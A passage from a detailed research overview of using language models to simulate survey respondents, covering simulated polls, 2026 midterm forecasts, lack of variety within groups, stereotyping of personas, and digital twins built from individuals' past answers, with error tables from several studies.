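The questions are paraphrased. An average error of 14.5 points is large for these questions. The 52 questions had 305 options in total, so on average 17% of people chose each option, and predicting 0% for every option would have given an average error of 17 points.

Morris and Leff also report that GPT-5.2's percentages rose by only 0.82 points for each one-point rise in the human percentages. They conclude that the model avoids extreme predictions and spreads its answers too evenly. The slope alone doesn't establish this, because predictions as extreme as the human results would also give a slope below 1 if they sometimes favored the wrong option. That explanation would fit better with Pew's finding that nearly all simulated respondents gave the same answer to some questions.

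These figures exclude questions that allowed several answers because the results on them were so poor. GPT-5.2 usually picked only one or two obvious options. It never chose 24 of the 77 options, including one that 40% of people had selected.

### A stronger simulation

Morris and colleagues next tried to build the best simulated poll they could, which they called THESEUS. It works in four main steps:

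1. The program draws 1,000 adult citizens from census records, with their age, sex, race, education, income and location.
2. Regression models trained on about 15,000 Verasight interviews assign each of them a party, an ideology, a vote in 2024, a view of their own finances and a main source of news.
3. GPT-5.4 reasons about each person and gives a probability for every answer to 16 questions, for example a 65% chance of approving of Trump.
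4. The program weights the simulated people to match the census and Verasight's figures for political attitudes, then adds up the probabilities.

In one version, GPT-5.4 also researched each topic and estimated the national result directly. The program then shifted everyone's probabilities by the same amount on a logarithmic scale until the total was halfway between this estimate and the original total.

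The average error over the 16 questions was 6.6 points. The table shows 11 of them.

| Question | Average error (points) |
|---|---|
| Vote for Congress, by party | 1.8 |
| Approval of President Trump | 2.1 |
| Easier immigration for skilled workers | 4.1 |
| Whether the military operation in Iran is a good use of money | 4.6 |
| Approval of new tariffs | 5.3 |
| Government health insurance for everyone | 6.5 |
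| Statehood for Washington, DC | 8.8 |
| Deporting all undocumented immigrants | 9.2 |
| Willingness to vote for a new party | 10.1 |
| Choice between tax cuts and social spending | 11.0 |
| How much people had heard about the US strike in Venezuela | 12.8 |

For comparison, the researchers repeatedly drew samples of 1,000 people from their real interviews and measured how far each sample was from the full set. THESEUS's error was close to that of the samples on the first two questions and well above it on most of the others.

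Much of the success on those two questions came from human data. Party, ideology and past vote explain more than 95% of the variation in people's answers to them, and THESEUS took its figures for all three from Verasight's interviews. The same interviews supplied the results it was scored against, although GPT-5.4 was never given those results. A simple regression would probably have done nearly as well as the language model on presidential approval. The interviews would cost about $65,000–70,000 to collect, so the simulation was not a free replacement for a survey.

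Step-by-step reasoning helped the most, lowering the average error from about 8.0 points to 6.7. Combining GPT with Claude made almost no difference, which suggests the two models share many biases. Adding current news to the prompts made most answers worse. The simulated people converged on the national figures in the news summary and lost much of their variety.

#### Errors that cancel in the total

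THESEUS was less accurate for groups than for the whole population. Its average error was 10.4 points for independents, 11.7 for Republicans and 13.8 for Democrats. Its simulated Republicans were not conservative enough and its simulated Democrats were not liberal enough, so both groups were too close to an even split.

A correct overall result can hide errors about subgroups. Suppose half a population is Republican and half is Democratic, and 90% of Republicans and 6% of Democrats approve of the president. Overall approval is 48%. A simulation that estimates approval at 78% among Republicans and 18% among Democrats is 12 points off for each group but still gives 48% overall. A campaign that used this simulation to decide which voters to contact would be badly misled, even though the overall figure matched national polls.

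These errors run in the opposite direction from those in Pew's experiment, where the simulated people exaggerated group differences. The two tests used different prompts and compared different groups, so both results can be right. In *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026), three leading models exaggerated group differences on some topics and understated them on others. Ratto compared the models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada, using groups defined by sex, age, education, race, income and employment. Giving every group the survey's average answer was more accurate than using the models' answers for each group. The personas therefore added more error than information about how groups differ, although the comparison is demanding because a researcher without a real survey wouldn't know the average.

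### Why more simulated people do not help

Simulating more people barely reduced the error in a study by Morris and colleagues, although interviewing more people makes a real poll more precise. The average error was 6.8 points with 500 simulated people and 6.7 with 5,000.

An estimate can be wrong by chance, because of who happened to be in the sample, or because of bias, which pushes every sample in the same direction. The typical size of the total error is

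$$\text{error} = \sqrt{b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}}$$

where $b$ is the bias, $\sigma$ is the spread of individual answers and $n$ is the number of respondents. Only the second term shrinks as the sample grows. For a yes-or-no question that divides people about evenly, $\sigma$ is 50 points, which gives these errors:

| Respondents | No bias | Bias of 6 points |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.2 | 6.4 |
| 5,000 | 0.7 | 6.0 |
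| 50,000 | 0.2 | 6.0 |

Interviewing more people makes a poll more accurate because each person has their own opinion, and errors from who happened to be selected tend to cancel out. Simulated people all get their answers from the same model. If it overestimates support for a policy among the kinds of people being simulated, adding another 4,500 will repeat the error. THESEUS had even less to gain from simulating more people than the table suggests, because it adds up probabilities and so avoids the randomness of drawing one answer per person.

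A large simulated sample can also make a wrong result look trustworthy. With 5,000 respondents, the usual formula gives a margin of error of about 1.4 points. If the bias is 6 points, the true figure lies far outside that margin.

### The 2026 midterm elections

Elections are a stricter test than polls because the result is a count of votes and can't be in a model's training data beforehand. Dimock (2026), in *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls*, named synthetic AI surveys and fake respondents among the reasons to expect polling problems that year.

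Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compared simulated and real polls in 14 competitive races. The researchers created 1,000 personas for each state, matching them to the 2024 election results and to Pew's national figures for party identification. They had GPT-6-sol, a recent OpenAI model, estimate how each persona would vote. They finalized the forecasts five weeks before the election and compared them with polling averages from the same day.

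They scored both with the root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the average squared error. It gives large misses more weight than the mean absolute error does. Errors of 2 and 10 points, for example, have a mean absolute error of 6 but a root-mean-square error of 7.2. The errors here are in the margin between the two parties' candidates. An error in the margin is twice the error in each candidate's share, so an error of 8.3 points in the margin is about 4 points in each share.

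| | Simulated polls | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error in the margin | 8.3 | 6.4 |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 | 3.8 |
| Error left after removing the lean | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The third row follows from the first two because the squared total error is the squared lean plus the squared remaining error. About two thirds of the gap in squared error between the two methods came from the simulation's greater lean. The methods were closer in how well they told the races apart, with remaining errors of 6.0 and 5.1 points.

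*A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (Keeter, 2026) found that real pre-election polls also understated the Democrats' advantage, though they generally captured the direction of the election. The simulation may have understated it more because its personas matched the voters of 2024, when Republicans did better. A model that predicts from how someone voted last time could easily underestimate how many people have changed their minds. Verasight's comparison with the CNN Voter Poll fits this explanation, since the simulation was least accurate for young voters, independents and people who had not voted in 2024. The simulation's group results correlated at 0.79 with the real ones, but the differences between groups were too small.

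Fourteen races are a small test, and a national swing affects all of them together. The difference in winners is only one race. The result is good evidence that this simulation did not beat the polls, but weaker evidence of how far it would trail them in another election. The vote counts were also preliminary, dating from two days after the election.

In *Polling Without People* (2026), published in a journal of the American Political Science Association, an academic team led by Jonaitis and Corcoran made a different kind of simulation for the House of Representatives. They drew on research into how people answer survey questions. They gave each persona a biography, memories of important events and, in some cases, exposure to the news. The personas went through several stages of thought before answering whether they would vote and for whom. The researchers then used regression and population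 data to turn one week's answers into national and district estimates.

The additions moved the estimates towards the Democrats, compared with personas that had only demographic facts. This was the right direction, judging by the polls, but the simulation went much too far, giving the Democrats a lead of 18.7 points when the polling average was 8.7. Personas that formed their judgement from news seemed to favour the Democrats even more than those that saw no news, though this difference was very uncertain. Since the polls generally understated the Democrats' advantage, the simulation's error against the actual result may have been smaller than 10 points.

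Jonaitis and colleagues' simulation was too favourable to Democrats, while Verasight's was too favourable to Republicans. Language models' political bias depends on how the researcher describes the people and what the prompt tells the model to consider, so a pollster can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount.

### What a simulation company reports

Companies that sell simulated respondents report much smaller errors. StatSocial's *How Accurate Are AI Surveys?* gives an average error of 3.3 points for its digital twins in "core behavioral surveys" on topics such as shopping, sports and health. It compares this with 5–6 points for typical online samples of volunteers, which agrees with the 5.8 that Mercer and Lau found. The company acknowledges Verasight's results but argues that its twins differ because each is built from a real person's observed behaviour, while most synthetic panels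 rely on demographic averages.

This argument is reasonable, since Verasight's personas did worst on questions about personal experience and habits. But the 3.3-point figure covers only the surveys that StatSocial counts as core. Of the more than 40 surveys in its validation, 19 had an average error below 5 points, so over half averaged 5 points or more. StatSocial also chose the surveys and scored its own product.

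Another problem is that the benchmarks come from published work by Pew, Gallup, Nielsen and others, which a language model may have read in training. StatSocial's *Digital Twins Validation Benchmark Study* (2026) also advertises a result within 0.7 points of the 2024 popular vote for both candidates. That would be impressive if the company made the forecast before the election. After the election, the result was widely reported, and a model could match it without simulating anyone.

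### Inference or recall

Across the tests, simulated polls do best on questions that divide people by party and that the news covers heavily. They do badly on personal experience, practical trade-offs, recent events and subjects on which many people have no settled opinion. This may be because a model infers a person's answer from their party, or because it repeats published poll results from its training data. Questions about presidential approval can't show which explanation is right, because approval is both extremely partisan and the subject of thousands of polls.

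Some of Verasight's unusual questions are more informative. A "Trump Land" theme park doesn't exist, so a model is unlikely to have read a poll about visiting it. GPT-5.2 still came within 3.8 points, presumably because it could guess from each person's vote. The two questions about military action also support this explanation. The error was 4.6 points on whether the operation in Iran was worth the money, which party predicts well, but 12.8 points on how much people had heard about Venezuela, which party predicts poorly.

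THESEUS missed by 9.2 points on mass deportation, which pollsters have asked about many times. This is only weak evidence against the idea that the models simply remembered polls, because a remembered figure for a differently worded question would not have helped much. The THESEUS question specified that people would be deported regardless of other crimes or how long they had lived in the country, and small changes of wording can change real answers considerably.

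Recall may still account for part of the success on familiar questions. The results of the 2026 Senate races can't have been in GPT-6-sol's training data, and its forecasts were worse than the polls. GPT-3's largest error in vote share was for 2020, the only election in Argyle and colleagues' study that came after its training. Neither comparison is conclusive, because some elections are harder to predict than others and the Senate polls had large errors too. GPT-6-sol's training data might also have included early polls of those races. Verasight has simulated answers to several questions from the 2026 Cooperative Election Study, a large academic survey whose results are not yet public, which will test the method on answers that can't have been in any model's training data.

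When a model does well on a question because pollsters ask it constantly, someone commissioning a poll can read the real polls instead, as Morris and colleagues note about their own best results. A simulation would be most useful on a new question, but that is where its accuracy is lowest and there is no published figure to reveal an error.

A model that relies on published polls will also repeat their errors. In October 2026, the firm Wedgewood Polls admitted fabricating survey data. Several major poll aggregators, including The New York Times, had already used its numbers. *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026) reports that the firm's polls appeared in AI platforms' answers about 15 midterm races. Those platforms were answering voters' questions, not simulating respondents, but a model that looks up national figures to correct a simulated poll could pick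 up the same fabricated numbers.

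## Too little variety within groups and too much difference between them

A simulated poll can get the national figure right and still be wrong about every group in the population. Simulated answers commonly vary too little within each group and differ too much between groups. Statisticians can measure both errors by splitting the variance of the answers into variance within groups and variance between them.

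### Splitting the variance

Variance is the square of the standard deviation. For a yes-or-no question that a share $p$ of people answer with yes, it equals $p(1-p)$. If the population consists of groups, with group $g$ making up a share $w_g$ of it and supporting the proposal at a rate of $p_g$, then

$$p(1-p) = \sum_g w_g\, p_g(1-p_g) + \sum_g w_g\,(p_g - p)^2$$

The first sum is the variance within groups, which comes from people disagreeing with members of their own group. The second is the variance between groups, which comes from differences in the groups' averages.

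Suppose a population has two groups of equal size. In reality, 60% of the first group and 40% of the second support a policy, but a simulation estimates 95% and 5%.

| | Real people | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| Support in group A | 60% | 95% |
| Support in group B | 40% | 5% |
| Overall support | 50% | 50% |
| Variance within groups | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Variance between groups | 0.01 | 0.20 |
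| Total variance | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The simulation is off by 35 points for each group, but its topline and total variance are exactly right, so a researcher who checked only those two figures would find no error. Yet the simulated society is much more divided by group than the real one. Two real people disagree 52% of the time if they come from different groups and 48% of the time if they come from the same group. In the simulation, those rates are about 91% and about 10%.

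### Stating a distribution without being able to sample from it

A simulation produces figures like these if the model nearly always gives each group's most common answer. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) tested whether models can vary their answers instead. They gave GPT-4o a set of options with a probability for each, told it to pick one according to those probabilities, and repeated the request 200 times.

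When researchers told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, it answered A every time. When they swapped the probabilities, it switched to B, so the instruction did affect its answer, but it gave only the likelier one. In another test, they told it to choose 1 or 5 with equal probability and never 2, 3 or 4, and it always answered 1.

The researchers measured the error as the share of answers that would have to change to match the target (the total variation distance). If the target is 70% A and 30% B, always answering A gives an error of 0.30. They tried ten kinds of prompt on five targets. The table shows the average error for four of the ten kinds of prompt.

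| What the prompt asked for | Average error |
|---|---|
| One answer | 0.52 |
| One answer after step-by-step reasoning | 0.43 |
| One answer after working through a sampling procedure | 0.48 |
| The probability of every answer | 0.03 |

Reasoning helped little because a sampling procedure needs a random number. To answer A 70% of the time, for example, a model could pick a number from 1 to 100 and answer A if it is 70 or lower. But when the researchers asked GPT-4o for a random number from 1 to 100, it picked 42 in 78% of cases, which would produce A each time. When they ruled out 42, it picked 37 in 52% of cases. Raising the temperature can't solve the problem either, because on some targets GPT-4o preferred one answer so strongly that a 70/30 split would require a temperature of about 17, and the maximum is 2.

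In these tests the prompt contained the target, so a model could describe the distribution by repeating what it had just read. Opinion questions are a better test of whether it has learned how people's answers vary. Jang and colleagues used 100 questions from Pew surveys, each with a five-point scale, and 100 personas that specified race, sex, age, education, income and party. For a subset of these questions and personas, they ran each combination 50 times, and GPT-4o gave the same answer every time for 57% of the combinations. The combined answers of the 100 personas had an average error of 0.46 compared with Pew's results. When they instead asked GPT-4o once for the public's distribution of answers, without personas, the error was 0.22. Even on the 25 questions where GPT-4o's description was least accurate, it was closer to Pew's results than the personas' combined answers were.

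A fixed answer can be right for one person, who may answer the same way each time, but a persona with only six facts fits many people who disagree with each other. If the model always gives the same answer for that persona, the simulated group has no variance, and any variety in the sample comes from differences between groups.

Asking for the distribution works when a researcher wants only a total, but it doesn't produce individual respondents. To simulate individuals, Jang and colleagues varied the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the persona in the prompt. This reduced the error from 0.46 to 0.36. It also brought the simulated gaps between Democrats and Republicans closer to the real ones, raising the correlation from 0.57 to 0.68, so the added variety was not just noise. The personas were still much less accurate than the description.

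How the answers were collected may also explain why Pew's simulated groups differed too much, while the Democrats and Republicans in Verasight's THESEUS simulation differed too little. THESEUS collected probabilities, which avoids all-or-nothing answers.

### Where the uniformity comes from

Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, suggest that models give uniform answers because their training rewards accuracy. ("Das Man" is the philosopher Martin Heidegger's term for the anonymous "they" whose opinions people adopt.) A model matches the most people by always giving the most popular answer, as with the pairs of life stories, and Li and colleagues prove this for any number of options.

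This explanation fits training that rewards a single best answer, but not the initial training on text. Like Centaur's training on choices, initial training gives the best score to a model whose probabilities match the true shares, so it should preserve as much variety as the text contains.

Models without instruction tuning have less of this problem. Jang and colleagues compared three small models before and after instruction tuning, using the same kind of sampling test.

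| Model | Average error before tuning | Average error after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

Two other comparisons suggest that the tuning is responsible. OLMo-2 is an open model whose developers released a version from every stage of training. Its error rose from 0.24 before tuning to 0.32, 0.41 and 0.44 after the three stages of tuning. By contrast, a version of Qwen that had trained on trillions of additional words and symbols, but not on following instructions, had an error of 0.17. The researchers could make these comparisons only for models with 7 or 8 billion weights, though they found the same sampling failure in much larger tuned models.

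Going back to untuned models would not be enough to fix silicon samples. All three untuned models in the table still failed on both targets with five unequal options. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that untuned models divided their answers to real survey questions almost evenly among the options, whatever the question was. The resulting variety contains little information about people.

### Groups that do not add up

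In a real survey, the average for a group, such as women, is always the weighted average of the results for its subgroups, such as women of each race. Li and colleagues tested whether this also holds for simulated people.

They asked GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 3.1 two questions from the 2020 American National Election Studies, one on abortion and one on unauthorised immigrants. They had each model answer as 395 personas, which covered the combinations of sex, race, education and religion in the survey. They also asked the questions with less detailed personas and with no persona.

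For GPT-4 and the largest Llama, answers on abortion depended on how detailed the persona was. With no persona, or one that left out religion, the models' most common answer was that a woman should always be able to choose an abortion, which about half of the real respondents also said. When the personas included religion, the most common answer in the combined results was that the law should allow abortion only after rape or incest or to save the woman's life, which 23% of real respondents chose. GPT-4's expected rate of matching women's answers fell from about 50% when the persona contained only their sex to about 35% when the researchers combined the results of the most detailed personas.

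The lack of variety within groups could cause this reversal. Protestants and Catholics made up 57% of the respondents. If a model gives the restrictive answer for nearly all of them, that answer becomes the most common overall, even though many real Protestants and Catholics hold another view. Here, the more detailed persona added a stereotype that affected most of the sample instead of making the result more accurate.

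The results on immigration were more consistent across levels of detail, but mainly because the models gave almost everyone the same answer. In nearly all groups, GPT-4 and the two larger Llama models gave one option a probability above 95%. Among real people, one option had that much support in about 30% of the groups. The human figure overstates how much real groups agree, because the survey averaged about 16 respondents per group, and a group with one respondent is always unanimous.

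The smallest Llama gave more varied answers but was slightly less accurate. Li and colleagues see this as support for their theory that accuracy and variety trade off against each other. With only four models and two questions, though, the evidence for a general trade-off is weak.

### Party stereotypes and rare groups

Party is the strongest stereotype in simulations of American opinion. Shor and colleagues used regressions to compare which personal characteristics explained real and simulated answers to 30 policy questions from the 2021 Cooperative Election Study. The language models relied heavily on party for every issue, and there was much less evidence that they used other characteristics accurately.

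As a result, their errors were often much larger for partisans than for the public as a whole. The table shows the median error across the 30 questions, in percentage points.

| Model | Everyone | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.7 | 20.0 | 13.6 | 33.3 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 8.4 | 12.4 | 15.7 | 23.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 9.7 | 10.9 | 20.7 | 19.0 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 10.4 | 8.4 | 14.7 | 24.2 |

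Of these four models, Gemini 3 Flash had the largest errors for Democrats and Republicans but the smallest overall error, because its errors for the two parties largely cancelled out. Every model whose results the researchers broke down by party was less accurate for Republicans than for Democrats. The researchers also used all of each person's answers to place them on a single left-right scale. In 26 of 27 models, the typical simulated Democrat and Republican were farther apart than the real ones, and in 22 the distance was more than twice as large.

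Companies often recommend simulation for groups that are hard to reach. Shor and colleagues argue that accuracy gets much worse for such groups and give Black Republicans as an example, but their detailed figures, which are for GPT-3.5-Turbo, only partly support this. The average error was 26.9 points for Black Republicans and 29.0 for White Republicans, so by this measure the model was slightly more accurate for the rarer group. However, it correctly predicted which side the majority took on only 50% of the issues for Black Republicans, compared with 83% for White Republicans. Among Democrats, the average error was larger for Black people (20.8 points) than for White people (16.5). Being a Republican had a larger effect on the average error than belonging to a rare group.

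The researchers also tested whether the order of facts in a persona matters by giving GPT-3.5 the same facts about 200 people in 100 random orders. Estimated support for allowing abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the mother's life ranged from 21% to 41%. Support for cutting police spending ranged from 36% to 52%, enough to change which side had a majority. These ranges run from the lowest to the highest of the 100 results. The standard deviation was about 2 points on most questions, and some of that may come from randomness in GPT-3.5's answers. Most reorderings would therefore change the estimates little, but a researcher who used only one order could not know whether its result was an outlier.

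Language models stereotype people's musical tastes as well as their politics. In *Tastes without distinction*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 to simulate 9,249 respondents to an American arts survey, and asked whether they liked each of 17 kinds of music. The simulated people liked too many genres. The models also exaggerated the differences in taste between men and women and between racial groups, and reproduced outdated links between class and taste.

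### People who resemble no real respondent

Even if a simulation had the right averages for every group, the individuals in it could still be unrealistic. Kumagae and Kaneko showed that sets of simulated people leave some real people without a close match. They also measured how far the most unusual simulated people are from the nearest real person. A score of 1 means these simulated people are as close to a real person as one real person is to another.

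The two measures distinguish two kinds of failure. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.72 on the World Values Survey, so its simulated people stayed close to typical respondents and left out the unusual ones. Qwen3.5 9B scored 1.21 on the American National Election Studies, so some of its simulated people combined answers in ways that no real respondent came close to. Raising the reasoning effort or using a more powerful model shifted the results towards typical people, so better models may produce more believable individuals but a less varied population.

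Simulating more people improves coverage of the real population, but slowly. Kumagae and Kaneko compared 100 real people in each group with different numbers of simulated people who shared their characteristics. With 100 people simulated by Qwen, the coverage score was 1.27, where 1 is as good as another human sample. With 10,000, it was still 1.13. Roughly extrapolating this trend, they estimate that the three models they tested at this scale would need 500,000 to 700,000 simulated people per group to match the coverage of 100 real ones, though the improvement was already slowing.

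Common tests can miss this problem completely. One test checks whether two opinions rise and fall together from group to group. A program that drew each answer independently, so that no simulated person had a coherent set of views, scored 0.994 on the World Values Survey, almost as high as the 0.995 that two random halves of the human sample scored against each other. The test compares group averages, which don't change if people within a group swap answers.

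### Singapore and other languages

Most of these results are about Americans, and models are trained on a great deal of text about them. Singapore is a useful comparison because it is smaller and has several ethnic groups and religions. When Lam and colleagues simulated Singaporeans with GPT-5.4, the average answers were typically about 0.4 standard deviations from those of real Singaporeans, but the standard deviation of the simulated answers was only 24% of the human one.

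On 8 of the 27 questions, all the simulated people gave the same answer. Seven of these asked whether acts such as theft, bribery or benefits fraud can be justified. On benefits fraud, every simulated person chose 1, "never justifiable", on a ten-point scale, while the real answers averaged 2.5 with a standard deviation of 2.2. The main exception was homosexuality, where the simulated answers had 70% of the human spread. Lam and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.4 identifies it as a question on which Singaporeans are divided. On benefits fraud, variety disappeared both within and between groups, whereas in the example of the two groups the total variance stayed the same.

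*Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (Tan, Liu et al., 2026) used the same Singapore survey to test whether models can predict the most common answer in each of 98 groups, such as Chinese Buddhists or women aged 25 to 34. GPT-4.1 was right 57.4% of the time. The models tested were more accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian personas. The researchers then fine-tuned smaller models on some groups and tested them on combinations of characteristics that were not in the training data, where accuracy rose by an average of 17.4%. But the gaps between groups widened when the researchers accounted for how far each wrong answer was from the right one.

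This training also has a drawback for anyone who wants a realistic sample, because the correct answer for each group was always its most common one. A model that learned the task perfectly would predict the same answer to a given question for every Chinese Buddhist. Tan and colleagues also found that all the groups shared the same most common answer on 49 of the 214 questions, so the models had to learn that groups sometimes agree as well as how they differ. Religious values divided the groups most, and questions about trust and social ties divided them least.

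There is less evidence on whether it helps to ask in the population's own language. Li and colleagues describe a German study by Heyde, Haensch and Wenz, who gave GPT-3.5 personas in German, based on 1,905 respondents to a survey on the 2017 election. Each persona had 13 facts, including party and ideology. GPT-3.5 predicted votes more accurately than chance, which is easy when the prompt includes a person's party. The study did not test another language. Durmus and colleagues did compare languages and found that translating the questions brought no improvement.

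### People who know too much

Simulated people can also be too similar because they all know the right answer. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans and Replicate Human Subject Studies* (2023), Aher, Arriaga and Kalai repeated four classic experiments with language models. One tested the "wisdom of crowds", the finding that people's guesses about a quantity vary widely but are often close to the truth on average. With some models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, the simulated people were far more accurate than real people, an effect the researchers called "hyper-accuracy distortion".

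Later studies contain indirect signs of the same problem. In Verasight's first test, GPT-4o-mini's simulated people almost never answered "don't know", even on an unfamiliar question about zoning. In Lam and colleagues' Singapore study, nearly every simulated person agreed that immigration fills important job vacancies, while real Singaporeans were divided. GPT-5.4 may have produced one supposedly correct answer for everyone, as if the question were factual. But a model that always gives the most popular answer would produce similar results, so neither finding shows that excess knowledge is the cause. The cause matters for surveys that measure how many people hold a false belief or have heard of a product, because simulated answers that reflect too much knowledge would make the public look better informed than it is.

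### Speaking for other people

The case against using models to speak for social groups is partly statistical and partly moral. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, base it on three premises:

- Text rarely identifies its author's race, gender or disability. When it mentions an identity, the author may well be an outsider, so an instruction to speak as a blind person may bring out what sighted people write about the blind.
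- Training rewards likely text, so a model will express a group's typical views and leave out the variety within it.
- A prompt that names only an identity treats that identity as the reason people differ, and can make differences between groups seem natural and fixed.

They call the resulting problems misportrayal, flattening and essentialising, and argue that these are worse than ordinary errors because of their history. For example, doctors, relatives and campaigners have often spoken for disabled people and pursued aims that disabled people did not share. Replacing members of such a group with a model would repeat that practice.

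#### The test with human participants

The researchers recruited 3,200 people in the United States and studied 16 identities, based on race, gender, age and disability. Some participants answered as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. They then gave the same questions to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two small open models, told them to speak from the perspective of each group, and checked which set of human answers the models' answers resembled more. They used six measures of similarity, for a total of 24 comparisons per question across the four models.

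When models were asked what it is like to have a certain identity in America, their answers as a White person were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 23 of 24 comparisons. The count was 18 for a person with impaired vision and 16 for a non-binary person. On two political questions, with 48 comparisons per group, the answers were closer to the imitations in 32 comparisons for non-binary people, 27 for people with impaired vision, and only 15 for White people. Tasks like judging whether a message is offensive showed no such effect. In one answer on immigration, GPT-4 wrote, as a person with impaired vision, that they could not fully see pictures of crowds at the border.

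These counts are weaker evidence than they look, because the six measures use the same answers and so are not independent. The problem also appeared only for certain groups and questions. The researchers attribute the result on White people to the fact that White Americans rarely mention their own race, so much of the text about being White comes from others.

The evidence for flattening was broader, with all four models giving less varied answers than people on nearly every measure. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 typically covered only three of five categories in 100 answers. The difference in category coverage may come partly from the method, since people categorised their own answers while GPT-3.5 categorised the models' answers. But measures based directly on the text also showed less variety in the models' answers.

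The evidence for flattening is stronger than the evidence for the premise about training. Training on text alone penalises a model for exaggerating a majority. Jang and colleagues' comparisons suggest that much of the uniformity comes from instruction tuning, which developers could change. Wang and colleagues, who tested models from 2023, expect the problems to persist in newer models trained in the same way. The Singapore results for GPT-5.4 support their prediction about flattening.

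#### Prompts without identity labels

Wang and colleagues tested ways of reducing the harm. One was to replace a label such as "Black man" with a name common in that group, such as Darnell Pierre, because text is more often linked to its author's name than to a stated identity. This often brought the answers for Black men and Black women closer to what members of those groups wrote, with exceptions such as Llama 2's answers for Black men. It worked less well for White men and women. Names also can't replace labels for groups such as people with impaired vision, because a name doesn't reveal a disability.

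Raising GPT-4's temperature to 1.4 made its vocabulary as varied as people's, but only by making the text incoherent, and its answers still varied less in meaning than people's did. Digital twins also tend to vary too little.

Identity labels were unnecessary when the aim was only to collect many different ideas, such as ways people might misuse a new app. Models given random personal details (such as having a cat named George), personality types or star signs produced at least as wide a range of answers as models given a race, gender or age. This works because collecting ideas doesn't require knowing how common each one is in a real group.

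Wang and colleagues consider the use of simulated people easier to justify in pilot studies, or when the material would distress human participants. But they argue that better technology would not settle the moral question, because even an accurate simulation lets researchers leave people out of decisions about themselves.

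## Simulating particular people from their own past answers

A digital twin is meant to simulate one particular person, whereas a demographic persona fits thousands. The twin's prompt contains things that person has said or chosen, and researchers test it by asking the twin and the person the same new questions. Some pollsters use "digital twin" more loosely for detailed personas, such as the simulated voters in Morris and colleagues' THESEUS.

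Building a twin usually requires no training. *Twin-2K-500* puts every question a participant answered in the model's prompt, along with the options and the participant's choice, then asks the model how this person would answer a new question. Other studies use an interview transcript instead of a questionnaire.

### Two-hour interviews with 1,052 people

A 2024 study by Joon Sung Park and colleagues at Stanford University raised hopes for digital twins. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. It followed the script of an existing interview project about people's life stories and views on social issues, and added its own follow-up questions. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, took a personality test and played economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

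The twins matched participants' survey answers 85% as accurately as the participants matched their own when retested, a ratio called relative accuracy. This figure means little without the score of a model that knows nothing about the individual. The 2026 version of the study, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, provides that score and rebuilds the twins with Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model than the GPT-4o used in the earlier analysis.

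| Basis of the prediction | Survey answers matched | Relative accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The sample's most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| A short self-description | 59.7% | 75% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% |
| The person's other survey answers | 69.3% | 87% |
| The interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

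Giving everyone the most common answer, which requires knowing nothing about individuals, has a relative accuracy of 75%. A score of 100% would mean matching people's answers as well as they match their own. The 85% from 2024 closes less than half of that gap, and the best of the new twins close about two thirds of it.

The interviews gave the model information that demographic facts did not. They contained the answer to about one survey question in ten and a basis for inferring the answer to another four in ten. For instance, if a participant mentioned being a full-time student, the model could infer that they had no supervisor at work. Park and colleagues had removed 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview script. Deleting 80% of each transcript lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%, and replacing the transcript with a bulleted summary lowered it to 68.7%. The model therefore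 relied mostly on facts about people's lives and views, and much less on how they spoke.

None of this information helped predict choices in the economic games, in which people decided how much money to share with or entrust to others. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's average error was 0.27 when it was given demographic facts and 0.29 when it was given both the interview and the survey. Predicting the sample average for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and participants differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21.

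### A public set of twins

Outside researchers could not repeat the 2024 study in full because the interviews are private. *Twin-2K-500* provides data that anyone can use. In early 2025, 2,058 Americans spent an average of 2.4 hours answering 500 questions on their personality, reasoning, economic preferences and other subjects. The researchers held back 17 tasks to test the twins. Sixteen were well-known experiments on biases in judgement, and one asked people whether they would buy various products at given prices.

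Twins built with GPT-4.1 mini had an accuracy of 71.7%, compared with 81.7% for the participants' own repeated answers, so their relative accuracy was about 88%. But random answers scored 59.2%, a relative accuracy of 72%, because the score gives partial credit for answers close to the participant's own. Versions that used summaries, other models, step-by-step reasoning or fine-tuning on 500 people all scored between 67.9% and 71.9%.

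The twins did worst where people tend to be uninformed or to choose badly. In one experiment, an irrelevant high or low number influences people's estimates of how many African countries belong to the United Nations. The number had no such effect on the twins, and 98.8% of them gave the correct answer, 54. In another experiment, a vaccine protects against a flu that kills 10% of those who catch it, but the vaccine carries a 5% risk of death. About 45% of people refused the vaccine, compared with only 4% of the twins.

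### The Columbia mega-study

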